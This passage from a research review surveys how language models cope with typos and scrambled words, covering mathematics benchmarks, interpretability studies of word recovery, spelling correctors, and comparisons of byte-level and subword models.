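| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 82.6% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8% | 71.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1% | 40.7% | 1.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 35.8% | 6.9% |
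| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 14.0% | 2.0% |

DeepSeek-Reasoner, which works through a problem at length before answering, lost only four points on text that people can hardly read, but it failed most of the problems when each word had four typos.

Zhuo and colleagues attribute the difference to what happens to the letters. A full scramble keeps all of them. If "bolts" becomes "tsolb", the only common words with those letters are "bolts" and "blots", and in a problem about cloth, the context shows that "bolts" is right.

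Four typos, by contrast, could change "bolts" like this:

1. Delete the "l": "bots"
2. Replace the "b" with "v": "vots"
3. Swap the "o" and the "t": "vtos"
4. Insert a "q": "vtqos"

The same four steps also turn "boots", "boats" and "bouts" into "vtqos", because the deletion removes the only letter that tells these words apart. A reader would have to work out the word from context, but the surrounding words have four typos each too.

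When Zhuo and colleagues applied each kind of edit separately to the problems given to Qwen3-30B, deletions did the most harm and insertions the least. This fits the explanation, since an insertion removes nothing. Deletions were also the most important edit in Karpukhin and colleagues' German translation experiments.

Still, keeping the letters isn't enough by itself, since every model was given the same letters in the scrambled problems and the scores in the table range from 14 to 90 per cent. Extra reasoning doesn't always help either. Qwen3-235B scored 71.6 per cent on fully scrambled text when it answered directly and 58.0 per cent in its "thinking" mode.

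The comparison also changes more than one thing, because a scramble and a set of four typos don't move a word equally far from its correct spelling. A stricter test would use pairs of misspellings at the same edit distance from the correct word, such as "jugde" and "junpe", and put both into the same sentences.

### Telling the model to rewrite the problem

Qwen3-30B hardly needed an instruction to rewrite scrambled problems. It already wrote out a cleaned-up version in more than 98 per cent of its responses. Zhuo and colleagues therefore tried two instructions, one telling it to rewrite the problem and one telling it not to:

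| Noise | No instruction | Told to rewrite | Told not to rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of words scrambled | 71.6% | 76.0% | 68.8% |
| 50% of words scrambled | 60.5% | 64.6% | 56.6% |
| 70% of words scrambled | 51.3% | 51.8% | 43.1% |
| 100% of words scrambled | 40.7% | 34.5% | 35.0% |
| Typos in 30% of words | 48.2% | 48.7% | 47.6% |
| Typos in 70% of words | 12.2% | 9.1% | 14.5% |

When some of the words were still intact, rewriting helped, and the gap between the two instructions was seven to nine points. When every word was scrambled, both instructions lowered the score by about six points, so the extra instruction may itself have done some harm.

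Rewriting did little for problems with typos. The difference of about one point at the lowest typo rate could easily be chance, and at the higher rate the model did better when told not to rewrite. This would be expected if the typos had removed information, because a model can't copy a letter that is no longer there. Instructions to clean up the text helped much more when Zhuo and colleagues inserted invisible characters, which leave every letter in place.

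Qwen3-30B also judged whether its own rewritten problems were correct. With every word scrambled, it approved 47.7 per cent of them but solved only 62.6 per cent of those it approved, compared with 94.1 per cent of clean problems. With four typos in every word, it approved 16.2 per cent and solved 3.3 per cent of those. It probably approved many versions that were wrong. To separate misreading from bad arithmetic, a tester should compare the rewritten numbers and relationships with the original problem, or have people do it.

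### Guessing and remembering

Simply combining the numbers in a problem can't explain much of DeepSeek-Reasoner's result on scrambled problems. The problems with typos had the same visible numerals, and it solved only 16 per cent of them. Qwen3-30B solved about 1 per cent.

Memory is harder to rule out because GSM8K is public. A model that has seen the robe problem may need only "robe", "bolts" and the numeral 2 to recall the rest, including the answer. Scrambling leaves more of these clues than the typos do, so memory could also contribute to the gap between the two.

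Zhuo and colleagues did not run two checks that could help show whether a model is relying on memory. One is to change the numbers. If the robe takes 4 bolts of blue fiber instead of 2, the correct total is 6, and a model that still answers 3 is probably relying on memory. The other is to write new problems that are as hard as the originals when spelled correctly, and see whether scrambling lowers the score more on the new ones.

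Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, guarded against memorisation by scrambling sentences from news quizzes published between March and August 2023, which the models were unlikely to have seen. The models had to restore 418 sentences in which every letter of a word could move. GPT-4 removed more than 96 per cent of the edit distance between the scrambled sentences and the originals, and GPT-3.5 removed about 73 per cent. GPT-4's success on recent news is good evidence that a model can unscramble text it hasn't memorised.

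Cao and colleagues also gave models 346 multiple-choice questions with a scrambled passage containing the answer. To find out how many questions a model could answer without the passage, they made another version with random letters in place of the real ones. They then calculated:

relative performance gain = (scrambled score − random-letter score) ÷ (clean score − random-letter score)

A result of 0 means the model did no better with the scrambled passage than with random letters, and 100 per cent means it did as well as with the clean one. GPT-4 reached 87.8 per cent. The same baseline would suit GSM8K. A tester could replace every letter with a random one, leave the numerals in place, and count the problems a model still solves.

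GPT-4 did well on mathematics too. On AQuA-RAT, a set of five-choice algebra problems, scrambling the question lowered its score from 66.9 to 64.2 per cent, while GPT-3.5 fell from 52.8 to 29.9. But AQuA-RAT was already public, so GPT-4 may have memorized these questions too.

These models are now old, and the study is mainly useful for its method. Cao and colleagues also trained Llama 2 13B further on simple Wikipedia articles with some of the words scrambled, and it became better at restoring scrambled news. Training on swaps of neighbouring letters helped as well, mainly when the first letter stayed in place. So a model can learn to restore scrambled words by training on misspelled text, though this doesn't show that GPT-4 learned it that way.

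### An unexplained collapse in accuracy

One result in Zhuo and colleagues' study should make readers cautious about the others. They put a short story before each problem, about a girl at an arcade who has to solve it before the staff will turn on her game. The story contains nothing that helps with the mathematics. They tried three lengths with Qwen3-30B:

| Noise | No story | Short story | Medium story | Long story |
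|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 93.6% | 3.5% | 93.2% |
| 70% of words scrambled | 51.3% | 56.9% | 55.8% | 58.3% |
| 100% of words scrambled | 40.7% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

The score of 3.5 per cent on clean problems with the medium story is probably a misprint for 93.5, since the model scored far higher with the same story and heavy noise. The fall from 40.7 to about 1 per cent is harder to dismiss as a misprint, because it occurred with all three stories. The paper says accuracy stays the same or improves with longer text under this kind of noise, and doesn't explain this exception.

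The collapse could be an experimental error or a real effect. The paper's wording suggests that the program scrambled the story along with the problem, so the model may have worked mainly on the story or failed to identify where the problem began. Another possible explanation is that the model had memorised the problems but recognised them in scrambled form only when they stood alone. That wouldn't explain why the story did no harm at 70 per cent, unless a few intact words were enough to show where the problem started.

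The easiest way to find out why the score fell would be to repeat the run with a clean story before the scrambled problem, and then with a scrambled story before a new problem. Zhuo and colleagues tried the stories only on Qwen3-30B, so we don't know whether DeepSeek-Reasoner's score of 90.4 per cent would fall if they were added.

### How models put words back together

When Qwen3-30B rewrites a garbled problem, it produces ordinary words and word fragments instead of spelling each word letter by letter. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that the model works out the words internally before writing them. Other researchers have looked for this process inside the network, which handles text in a series of steps called layers.

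Kaplan and colleagues took words that are normally a single token in Llama 2 7B, and either split them into several tokens or gave them a typo. They then checked whether the model's internal state at the end of the word was closest to the original word. In the best layer, it was for more than 80 per cent of the split words but only about 40 per cent of those with typos. So even one typo does harm beyond breaking up the tokens.

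In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use these recovered words. They gave models correctly spelled questions with one token per character and removed the part of the internal state that corresponded to each recovered word. Accuracy fell substantially when they did this from the early layers onwards, but hardly changed when they started in later layers. Stopping the letters of a word from exchanging information in the early layers reduced both word recovery and accuracy.

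This is stronger evidence than finding the words in the network. But the number of recovered words is a poor guide to how well different models cope. On a set of school science questions, Qwen2.5-7B recovered at most 54 per cent of the original tokens and lost 2.3 points of accuracy, while Llama 3.2 3B recovered 70 per cent and lost 35.8 points. Yang and colleagues find that early recovery correlates with robustness among related models, but they can't fully explain the differences between model families.

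Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, tested three Llama models on scrambled words of at least ten letters. They shuffled between a quarter and all of the inner letters and kept the first and last in place. "Relationship", for example, became "relatinioshp". They also replaced anywhere from none to all of the surrounding words with underscores. For each version, they measured how similar the model's internal state at the end of the scrambled word was to its state for the correct word, on a scale where 1 means identical direction.

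The similarity came close to 1 by the final layer when a quarter of the inner letters were shuffled, but reached only about 0.5 when all of them were. Removing the context made almost no difference in either case. Wei and colleagues conclude that models rebuild scrambled words mainly from their letters and hardly use context.

That conclusion is probably too broad. Few long words share all their letters with another word, so models rarely need context to identify them. Context matters much more for short words that look the same once scrambled, such as "form" and "from". The measurement also stops at the end of the scrambled word, before these models have processed anything that follows. In a real question, later words may reveal what the scrambled one meant.

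Wei and colleagues also identified attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens, that concentrate on the pieces of a scrambled word. Attention to the pieces rose as the word became more scrambled. However, each correct word was a single token and each scrambled word was several, so adding up attention over more tokens could by itself have raised the total.

*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* avoids this problem by comparing each typo with the correct spelling split into the same number of tokens. For example, it compares "you / neg" with "y / oung". It then looks for neurons, the network's individual processing units, that respond more to the typo than to the correct word, whether that word is split to match the typo or tokenized normally.

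Researchers switched off the 0.5 per cent of neurons that responded most to typos, then had Gemma 2 2B name words from their definitions. Its accuracy fell from 86 to 73 per cent with one typo, but also from 100 to 84 per cent on clean text. Switching off random neurons did little harm, so the selected neurons are important, but they also help the model process ordinary text. The method can't distinguish neurons that repair typos from those that typos disrupt.

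Zhuo and colleagues suggest another explanation, based on rotary position encoding, a common way of representing each token's position in a model. It represents nearby positions similarly, so a model may treat the letters of a scrambled word as a group whatever their order. They didn't test this conjecture, and it can't explain why some models do so much better than others, because the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models all use forms of this encoding. A fair test would be to train two small models that differ only in their position encoding.

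### Correcting the text first

A spelling corrector gives the model ordinary words and mostly ordinary tokens again. If the score doesn't rise, the noisy text may have lacked the necessary information, the corrector may have made too many mistakes, or the model may already have understood the text.

Belinkov and Bisk ran a spelling checker on the noisy text before translating it. This recovered less than a third of the lost BLEU points in French and German, and none in Czech. A perfect correction would have restored the clean score, so the results depend as much on the checker as on the translation system.

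Peters and Martins used two correctors on English text. JamSpell is a fast program that considers three words at a time, while their version of mT5 is a neural network with 1.2 billion parameters. To measure their quality, Peters and Martins compared the corrected text with the original using chrF, a score from 0 to 100 based on shared runs of characters. With an error in every word, the scores were:

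| Error | No correction | JamSpell | mT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | 40.0 | 75.5 | 85.8 |
| Missing letter | 47.0 | 63.5 | 83.2 |
| Doubled letter | 68.2 | 91.7 | 95.0 |
| Keyboard substitution | 45.7 | 78.0 | 87.9 |

Text with missing letters was the hardest to correct, even though it was closer to the original before correction than text with swapped letters. This again suggests that losing a letter is worse than moving one.

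In translation from English to French, when at least half of the words had errors, correcting the text with mT5 first raised the score of OPUS, the weakest system, by more than 40 COMET points. Much of the score OPUS had lost could therefore be recovered from the noisy text. NLLB and Tower gained less, and GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with correction than without it. GPT-3.5 was apparently better at interpreting the errors than the correctors were, and each wrong correction replaced the letters it would otherwise have had to work from.

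A tester should also run the corrector on clean text to see what damage it does by itself. In this case the damage was very small. JamSpell never lowered the COMET score by more than half a point, and mT5 never lowered it by more than 0.11.

On the real Reddit comments in MTNT, however, both correctors lowered the score of every system by at least one point. With Tower as the translator, correction with mT5 improved 29.2 per cent of the comments and made 34.5 per cent worse. These comments contain so few misspellings that a corrector has little to fix and many chances to change something that was right. The drop after correction therefore doesn't mean that the spelling errors were harmless.

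### Matching results to causes

No single run settles the matter, but some patterns of results point to particular causes:

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Correct text in unusual tokens lowers the score about as much as typos do | Broken tokens |
| Unusual tokens cost little, but typos cost a lot and correction restores most of the loss | The model fails to recover words that the text still identifies |
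| Scrambling costs little, but deletions and substitutions cost a lot | Missing letters |
| Neither people nor a good corrector can recover the words | The text has lost the information |
| The score rises when the model has to rewrite the text first | The model can recover the words but doesn't always do so |
| People confirm that the rewritten problem is correct, but the answer is wrong | A reasoning error, not a reading error |
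| The model still scores well when random letters replace the real ones | Guessing from the numbers or answer choices |
| Scrambling costs much more on new problems than on equally hard public ones | Memory of the public problems |
| Correction lowers the score on clean text as well | Mistakes by the corrector |

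## Comparing models that read subwords, characters and bytes

Because a typo can't break up a single character or byte, a simple hypothesis is that models reading such small units should lose less accuracy on misspelled text. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, show how several tokenizers split "doctor" and the typo "doctro":

| Tokenizer | Correct word | Typo | Original units still in place |
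|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | doctor | doct / ro | 0 of 1 |
| Llama 3.2 | doctor | do / ct / ro | 0 of 1 |
| Bytes | d / o / c / t / o / r | d / o / c / t / r / o | 4 of 6 |

In English each letter is one byte, so a character-level model gets the same sequence as a byte-level one. A Chinese character takes three bytes, so one wrong character can change three units of a byte-level model's input.

Tao and colleagues tested five kinds of tokenizer and found that replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting a whole word changed only 1.0 to 1.7.

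### Translation systems that don't fit the hypothesis

In Belinkov and Bisk's tests, char2char and charCNN were vulnerable to typos even though they read characters, because a typo breaks the letter sequences that their filters detect. Belinkov and Bisk also built a system that represents each word by the average of its letters, so that letter order can't affect it. It scored 27.53 BLEU on both scrambled and clean German, while charCNN scored 34.79 on clean German. Keyboard substitutions cut the averaging system's score to 3.34, which was lower than charCNN's score on the same noise.

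Among subword systems, the number of extra tokens is a poor guide to the loss. Peters and Martins counted the tokens per English word before and after adding keyboard errors:

| System | Clean text | Keyboard errors | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 1.25 | 2.71 | 117% |
| NLLB | 1.40 | 2.20 | 57% |
| Tower | 1.42 | 2.47 | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.24 | 2.23 | 80% |

OPUS and GPT-3.5 split clean English into almost the same number of tokens per word. Under noise, OPUS's words break into more pieces, but only by half a token per word. Its fitted loss in English-to-French translation was still 73 COMET points, against 8 for GPT-3.5. NLLB had the fewest tokens per misspelled word, yet it lost 25 points.

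The contrast is sharper in Korean, where Tower's tokenizer splits even correctly spelled words into 6.37 tokens on average, close to reading bytes, while NLLB's splits them into 2.03. With a swap in every word, Tower's tokens stayed much closer to the clean ones (an overlap of 50.0 on a scale of 100, against 27.6 for NLLB), but Tower still lost slightly more, 26 points against 23. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that tokens are unimportant, but Tower's smaller, more stable tokens weren't enough to make it more robust than NLLB.

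### Tests that favour small units

*ByT5* (2021) introduced a byte-level counterpart to mT5, a multilingual subword model. The versions compared here have 1.23 billion parameters each, but text is much longer in bytes than in tokens, so ByT5 read about four times less of it in its initial training. On XNLI, after further training on clean text, the results were:

| Noise in the test | mT5 | ByT5 |
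|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 81.1 | 79.7 |
| A tenth of characters deleted | −18.3 | −11.4 |
| A fifth of characters repeated | −12.3 | −5.9 |
| Capitals with a space after each letter | −34.4 | −24.4 |
| All capitals | −8.1 | −1.7 |
| Random capitals | −19.2 | −5.9 |

ByT5 lost less performance under each of the five kinds of noise, even though it was trained on less text. Only two of the five, deletions and repetitions, resemble typos, but later papers on byte-level models mostly use the same set.

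Tao and colleagues fine-tuned CANINE, which reads characters, and three subword models in the same way to judge how similar two sentences are. When a tenth of the characters were replaced, CANINE kept 70 per cent of its score on clean text, while the subword models kept 53 per cent on average. When a tenth of the words were deleted instead, all four models kept 85 to 90 per cent, so CANINE's advantage was specific to changed characters. Differences in the models' earlier training could account for part of that advantage.

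*KOMBO* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Korean. As the typo rate rose to 40 per cent, models that read characters or jamo declined gradually, while subword models fell much faster.

Models can also avoid text units altogether. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) compares BERT with PIXEL, which reads a picture of the text cut into small patches. At a typo rate of 40 per cent, BERT's input grew by almost 30 per cent, and the model lost 20.4 per cent of its clean accuracy on SST-2, a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. PIXEL lost 3.5 per cent, and its input length hardly changed.

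### Matching the text and the computation

Processing every byte separately takes a lot of computation. *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) introduced BLT, a model that groups bytes into patches. A small network reads the bytes, a large one processes the patches, and another small one turns the result back into bytes. BLT tends to start a new patch where the next byte is hard to predict. The researchers compared it with a subword model of Llama 3's design, trained on the same text with the same amount of computation. Both models have about eight billion parameters.

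*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) introduced H-Net, which learns during training where to divide the bytes. The paper compared H-Net with a subword model, also matching the text and computation, but at a smaller scale. The subword model had 1.3 billion parameters and H-Net had 1.6 billion.

Both teams used HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible of four endings to a passage. None of the four models had special training on noise. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

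| Noise | Llama 3 design | BLT | Subword model | H-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 80.6 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| Characters deleted | 53.8 | 58.2 | 30.7 | 34.7 |
| Characters repeated | 57.0 | 66.6 | 28.5 | 33.0 |
| Capitals with spaces | 45.6 | 57.9 | 31.6 | 31.1 |
| Random capitals | 55.3 | 65.7 | 28.0 | 44.1 |
| All capitals | 72.9 | 77.3 | 43.0 | 61.7 |

The BLT paper gives the model's average under noise as 64.3, but this seems to be a mistake. The five scores average 65.1, which also fits the paper's statement that BLT leads the matched model by 8 points. Llama 3.1, a subword model trained on 16 times as much text, averaged 64.3, so more training can make up most of that 8-point difference.

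The comparison slightly favours BLT because, after training, the researchers lowered the threshold for starting a new patch, which improved scores but required more computation during the test.

About four fifths of H-Net's advantage on noisy text comes from the two tests with unusual capitals. With deleted characters, its lead of 4.0 points is no larger than its lead on clean text. A likely reason for the result on capitals is that a byte-level model only has to learn 26 pairs of upper- and lower-case English letters, while a subword model has to learn how thousands of capitalised tokens relate to the ordinary ones. The number of changed units can't explain the result, because changing "doctor" to "DOCTOR" also changes every byte.

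The same study included LlamaByte, which processes single bytes throughout. To match the computation of the subword model with 760 million parameters, LlamaByte was limited to 210 million. It scored lower than the subword model both on clean text (40.5 against 54.5) and on text with deleted characters (28.1 against 29.9).

Two designs from 2026 add little evidence because the models scored close to the 25 expected from guessing on HellaSwag, so noise could not lower their accuracy much. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* changes how H-Net divides text and reports an average of 30.7 on noisy HellaSwag, against 30.5 for an H-Net of the same size. The byte-level model in *Going Deeper With Memories* averaged 29.00 over clean and noisy versions of HellaSwag, against 27.73 for a transformer.

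Models that group bytes may also lose some of the benefit of reading them. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, trained small models on general text mixed with a few exercises such as inserting a letter into a word. A model that worked on bytes throughout scored 55.8 per cent on the exercises, a subword model 33.1 and the grouped design most like BLT 17.8. Manipulating letters on request is a different skill from reading typos, so these models might rank differently on a noise test.

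### Changing only the tokenizer

Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models that differ only in their tokenizers, including one that reads bytes. Each has about a billion parameters, not counting its token tables, and was trained on 100 billion tokens in five languages. Native speakers then altered simple multiple-choice questions by hand.

The byte-level model had an average relative drop of 18 per cent across keyboard errors, scanning errors, deletions, missing spaces and other typos, compared with 22 per cent for all 14 models. Two subword models did equally well. In English alone, the byte-level model's drop was 14 per cent, close to the average of 15. Its advantage was clearer in Turkish, where its drop from keyboard errors was 13 per cent, compared with an average of 24. The English set has only about 28 questions for each kind of change, so one or two answers can shift a result by several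 points.

One of the subword models that tied with the byte-level one uses TokenMonster, a tokenizer with only 32,000 entries, all learned from English. TokenMonster limits how many ways the same word can appear as tokens, for instance by ignoring differences in capitalization. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this consistency helps. However, the model had the lowest scores of the 14 on clean text.

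All the models had the same token budget, so the byte-level model was trained on far less text, 100 gigabytes compared with 452 for the model with Llama 3.2's tokenizer. When Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four of the subword models on equal amounts of text, the models' robustness barely changed. They did not repeat this with the byte-level model, which had been trained on the least text.

They conclude that the tokenizer matters more than the model's size. That may be true of their whole benchmark, which also includes mathematical formatting and decorative lettering, but their results for noise suggest otherwise. Among models with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, the relative drop on noisy English was 20 per cent at 300 million parameters, 15 at one billion and 9 at seven billion. The largest model lost less than any of the 14 smaller ones, whatever their tokenizer.

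### Training on noise or on varied splits

A subword model can also learn to handle misspelled words. *ByT5* reports that deleting characters in the test lowered mT5's XNLI score by 18.3 points, but by 10.2 when characters were also deleted from the final training text. ByT5 lost 11.4 points without noisy training, so noisy training helped about as much as switching to bytes. ByT5 gained less from noisy training, which reduced its loss to 8.2 points. Tao and colleagues found a smaller benefit for BERT, which kept 59 per cent of its clean score instead of 52 after training on noisy text.

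Another option is to leave the spelling alone and vary the tokens. BPE-dropout does this by randomly skipping some of the tokenizer's merges during training, so a model sometimes gets "doctor" as "doct / or". Altıntaş and colleagues call it a promising compromise between subwords and bytes but didn't test it. A useful test would compare it with ordinary training on the same text and with training on typos.

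How a model represents each token can also affect its robustness. Models turn each token into a list of values called an embedding, and the embeddings of "doct" and "doctor" normally start out unrelated. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) builds them from the token's bytes, so that similar spellings start out with similar embeddings. On 110 pairs of clean and misspelled prompts, a small model with these embeddings was more robust overall than one with ordinary embeddings. Both used the same tokenizer, and typos lengthened their input by the same 8 per cent, so the number of tokens can't explain the difference.

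### What a fair comparison needs

A byte model and a subword model can't be matched on training text, computation and size all at once, because the same text takes several times more steps in bytes than in subwords. ByT5 had as many parameters as the subword model it was compared with but was trained on less text. LlamaByte was matched on text and computation but had far fewer parameters. Grouping bytes avoids much of this problem, but the models being compared then differ in design as well as in the units they read. H-Net, for example, also uses a different kind of layer to process its bytes.

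For someone deciding which model to build, the most useful comparison gives each model the same text and the same amount of computation. The test should include letter swaps, keyboard slips and deletions, with results reported separately for each.

Comparing subword and byte versions of the same trained model would remove more of the other differences. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted the subword model Olmo 3 7B to read bytes, using less than 1 per cent of a typical training budget. A tester could give both versions the same misspelled questions. The subword version would first need the same extra training, because that training included letter exercises that might by themselves help with typos.

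### How much unit size explains

To compare the experiments, each loss can be divided by the clean score above chance:

| Models | Characters changed | Loss with subwords | Loss with smaller units | What was equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mT5 and ByT5 | 10% deleted | 38% | 25% | Parameters |
| Three subword models and CANINE | 10% replaced | 47% | 30% | Final training |
| Llama 3 design and BLT | 10% deleted | 47% | 40% | Text and training computation |
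| Subword model and H-Net | 10% deleted | 83% | 74% | Text and computation |

When letters were deleted, models that read smaller units lost about a third less than subword models in the two loosely matched comparisons. In the closely matched comparisons, BLT lost only about a seventh less and H-Net about a tenth less. These closer comparisons deserve more weight, so unit size probably explains a small part of the loss from deleted letters. This makes sense, because a deleted letter is missing from the bytes as well as from the tokens. When letters were repeated, which removes no information, BLT's loss was 25 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the subword model, though H-Net's advantage was much smaller.

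These estimates come from a single benchmark and from models that group their bytes. Neither study tested swaps or keyboard slips, where unit size could matter more. Even so, unit size couldn't explain the gap between OPUS and GPT-3.5, because both read subwords and split clean English into pieces of almost the same size.

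## What tests of recent language models have found

Peters and Martins found that misspelled text worsened GPT-3.5's translations far less than those of older translation systems, and Zhuo and colleagues found a model that solves most mathematics problems even when every word is scrambled. But typos still lowered scores in nearly every test from 2025 and 2026. Most of these tests used open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The newest large model tested was OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

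### Everyday questions and school mathematics

Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. BoolQ has yes/no questions about a passage, and PIQA asks which of two methods would work for an everyday physical task. The others were HellaSwag and GSM8K. One word in ten had a single typo, either a keyboard substitution or a swap. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Benchmark | Reasoning | Clean | Keyboard substitution | Swap |
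|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | off | 88 | 77 | 87 |
| | high | 89 | 70 | 86 |
| PIQA | off | 95 | 79 | 88 |
| | high | 91 | 83 | 90 |
| HellaSwag | off | 83 | 77 | 86 |
| | high | 86 | 63 | 78 |
| GSM8K | off | 97 | 93 | 82 |
| | high | 96 | 87 | 73 |

Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so even a change of eight points can probably arise by chance. For example, when GPT-4o had to answer GSM8K problems directly, it got 42 right on clean text and 50 with keyboard typos. The falls of 15 and 23 points on GSM8K are too large to attribute to chance.

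Swaps lowered scores more than keyboard substitutions did on GSM8K, but not on the other three benchmarks. The four small open models in the study also lost 8 to 14 points more from swaps than from substitutions on GSM8K. The swaps could change numerals, which could explain the difference.

In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues also controlled where the typos went. They took GSM8K problems with an irrelevant sentence added and put swaps either in the part needed for the answer or in an irrelevant passage of the same length. Across the four small models, typos in the necessary part lowered scores by an average of 21.0 points. Typos in the irrelevant part lowered them by 2.5 points, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 6.2, so they may have done no harm.

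With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 lost an average of 5.0 points to swaps across the four benchmarks, while the small models lost 13 to 17. The gap was narrower for keyboard substitutions, with GPT-5.4 losing 9.3 points and the small models 11 to 15. But GPT-5.4 did no better overall than GPT-4o, a model from 2024, which lost 6.0 points to swaps and 8.0 to keyboard substitutions.

### Exam questions

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. These include MMLU, which has exam questions from many subjects, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. The average scores for six of the models were:

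| Model | Clean | With typos | Points lost | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 74.36 | 4.28 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5 | 73.97 | 64.65 | 9.32 | 12.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.53 | 73.99 | 7.54 | 9.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.71 | 66.44 | 9.27 | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41 | 58.92 | 7.49 | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48 | 34.16 | 9.32 | 21.4% |

Claude Opus 4.5 lost the least, but GPT-5 lost about as much as a Qwen model with four billion parameters. A large commercial model is therefore not always more robust than a small open one, at least when it has little room to reason. Claude lost 6.49 points when the program inserted runs of spaces into the text, which was more than it lost from typos.

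It's hard to say how much noise these questions contained. The typo program's settings gave each word a 50 per cent chance of being altered and each character a 50 per cent chance of a typo. Text with that many errors should be very hard to read. But when GPT-5 compared 2,400 altered questions with the originals, it judged that only five had lost information needed for the answer. Either the program made fewer typos than its settings suggest, or GPT-5 was too lenient.

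There is some evidence that the judge was lenient. Three people checked a smaller sample and agreed with the judge 94 per cent of the time. Since the judge passed almost everything, the people must have rejected roughly 6 per cent. Their sample also included questions with deleted, merged and split words, so the rate for typos alone could be higher or lower. If it was close to 6 per cent, unanswerable questions could account for much of Claude's 4.28-point loss.

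Typos don't lower every score. *LANTERN* (2026), a study of small open models, found that accuracy on MMLU fell steadily as typos increased, but accuracy on GPQA showed no clear pattern. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, two versions of Gemma 2 2B scored higher with typos than without. *LANTERN* suggests that GPQA's difficulty overshadows minor changes to the text; in other words, a model that mostly guesses has few correct answers to lose.

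### Eighteen small models on five tasks

Zhao and colleagues ran the widest comparison of small models, testing 18 from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families. The models have between one and 13 billion parameters, and each comes in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. The researchers used MulTypo to add typos at rates of 10, 40 and 70 per cent, left numbers intact, and put three worked examples in each prompt.

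Spelling noise lowered language inference scores the least. With noise at a 10 per cent rate, the instruction-tuned Qwen models' average score on XNLI, the inference test, hardly changed, while their score on Belebele, the reading test, fell from just over 50 to about 45. Scores on the mathematics test, MGSM, fell more. Qwen's fell from about 40 to about 27 at the 70 per cent rate, and Gemma's fell from about 48 to 33 at 40 per cent.

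Part of the difference between tasks comes from the scoring, because a guess is often right on XNLI but rarely on MGSM. The models also had only 200 tokens to work out and state each MGSM answer. If typos led a model to restate the problem or write a longer explanation, it could have run out of tokens before reaching the answer.

Zhao and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models on the 2025 and 2026 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, to see whether harder problems give the same result. Accuracy fell for nearly every model and language as typos increased, and the eight-billion-parameter model held up better than the smaller ones. The 2026 problems are recent enough that memorisation is less likely than with GSM8K. But each language had only 60 problems, so one answer changes a score by 1.7 points.

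Size helped in two of the three families. These are the relative drops for instruction-tuned models at a 10 per cent typo rate, averaged over all tasks and languages except AIME:

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

The largest Qwen model lost the same share of its score as the smallest. The large models also differ in size between families, from eight billion parameters for Qwen to 13 billion for OLMo.

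Instruction tuning raised scores on both clean and noisy text, but in many cases the tuned models lost at least as many points to typos as the base models. Giving the models one, three or five worked examples didn't narrow the gap between clean and noisy scores either, although the examples also contained typos and showed the correct answers. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 32B lost 7.54 points to typos without examples and 18.26 with them, though most of the other models changed much less.

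### Differences between languages

Zhao and colleagues also compared languages at the 10 per cent rate. A negative figure means that the score rose:

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Greek | −0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
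| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that noise harms models least in languages with plenty of training text and a Latin script, and that English is consistently among the most robust. Gemma's results fit this well. But Qwen's performance fell more in English than in German, French, Russian or Arabic, and OLMo's fell less in Bengali than in German.

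The averages also cover different tasks in different languages. XNLI has no Bengali version, so the Bengali average leaves out the task that typos affect least, and the Greek average leaves out mathematics because MGSM doesn't include Greek. The 200-token limit on answers may have increased the losses in Bengali and Hindi, because tokenizers often need more tokens for text in those languages. Qwen's loss of 17.5 per cent in Bengali is still large, but the choice of tasks and the token limit may account for part of it.

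The models did better at translating from misspelled English than from misspelled text in other languages, and the difference was especially clear for Armenian and Georgian. This probably reflects a model's proficiency in the source language, since the typos are always in the source text.

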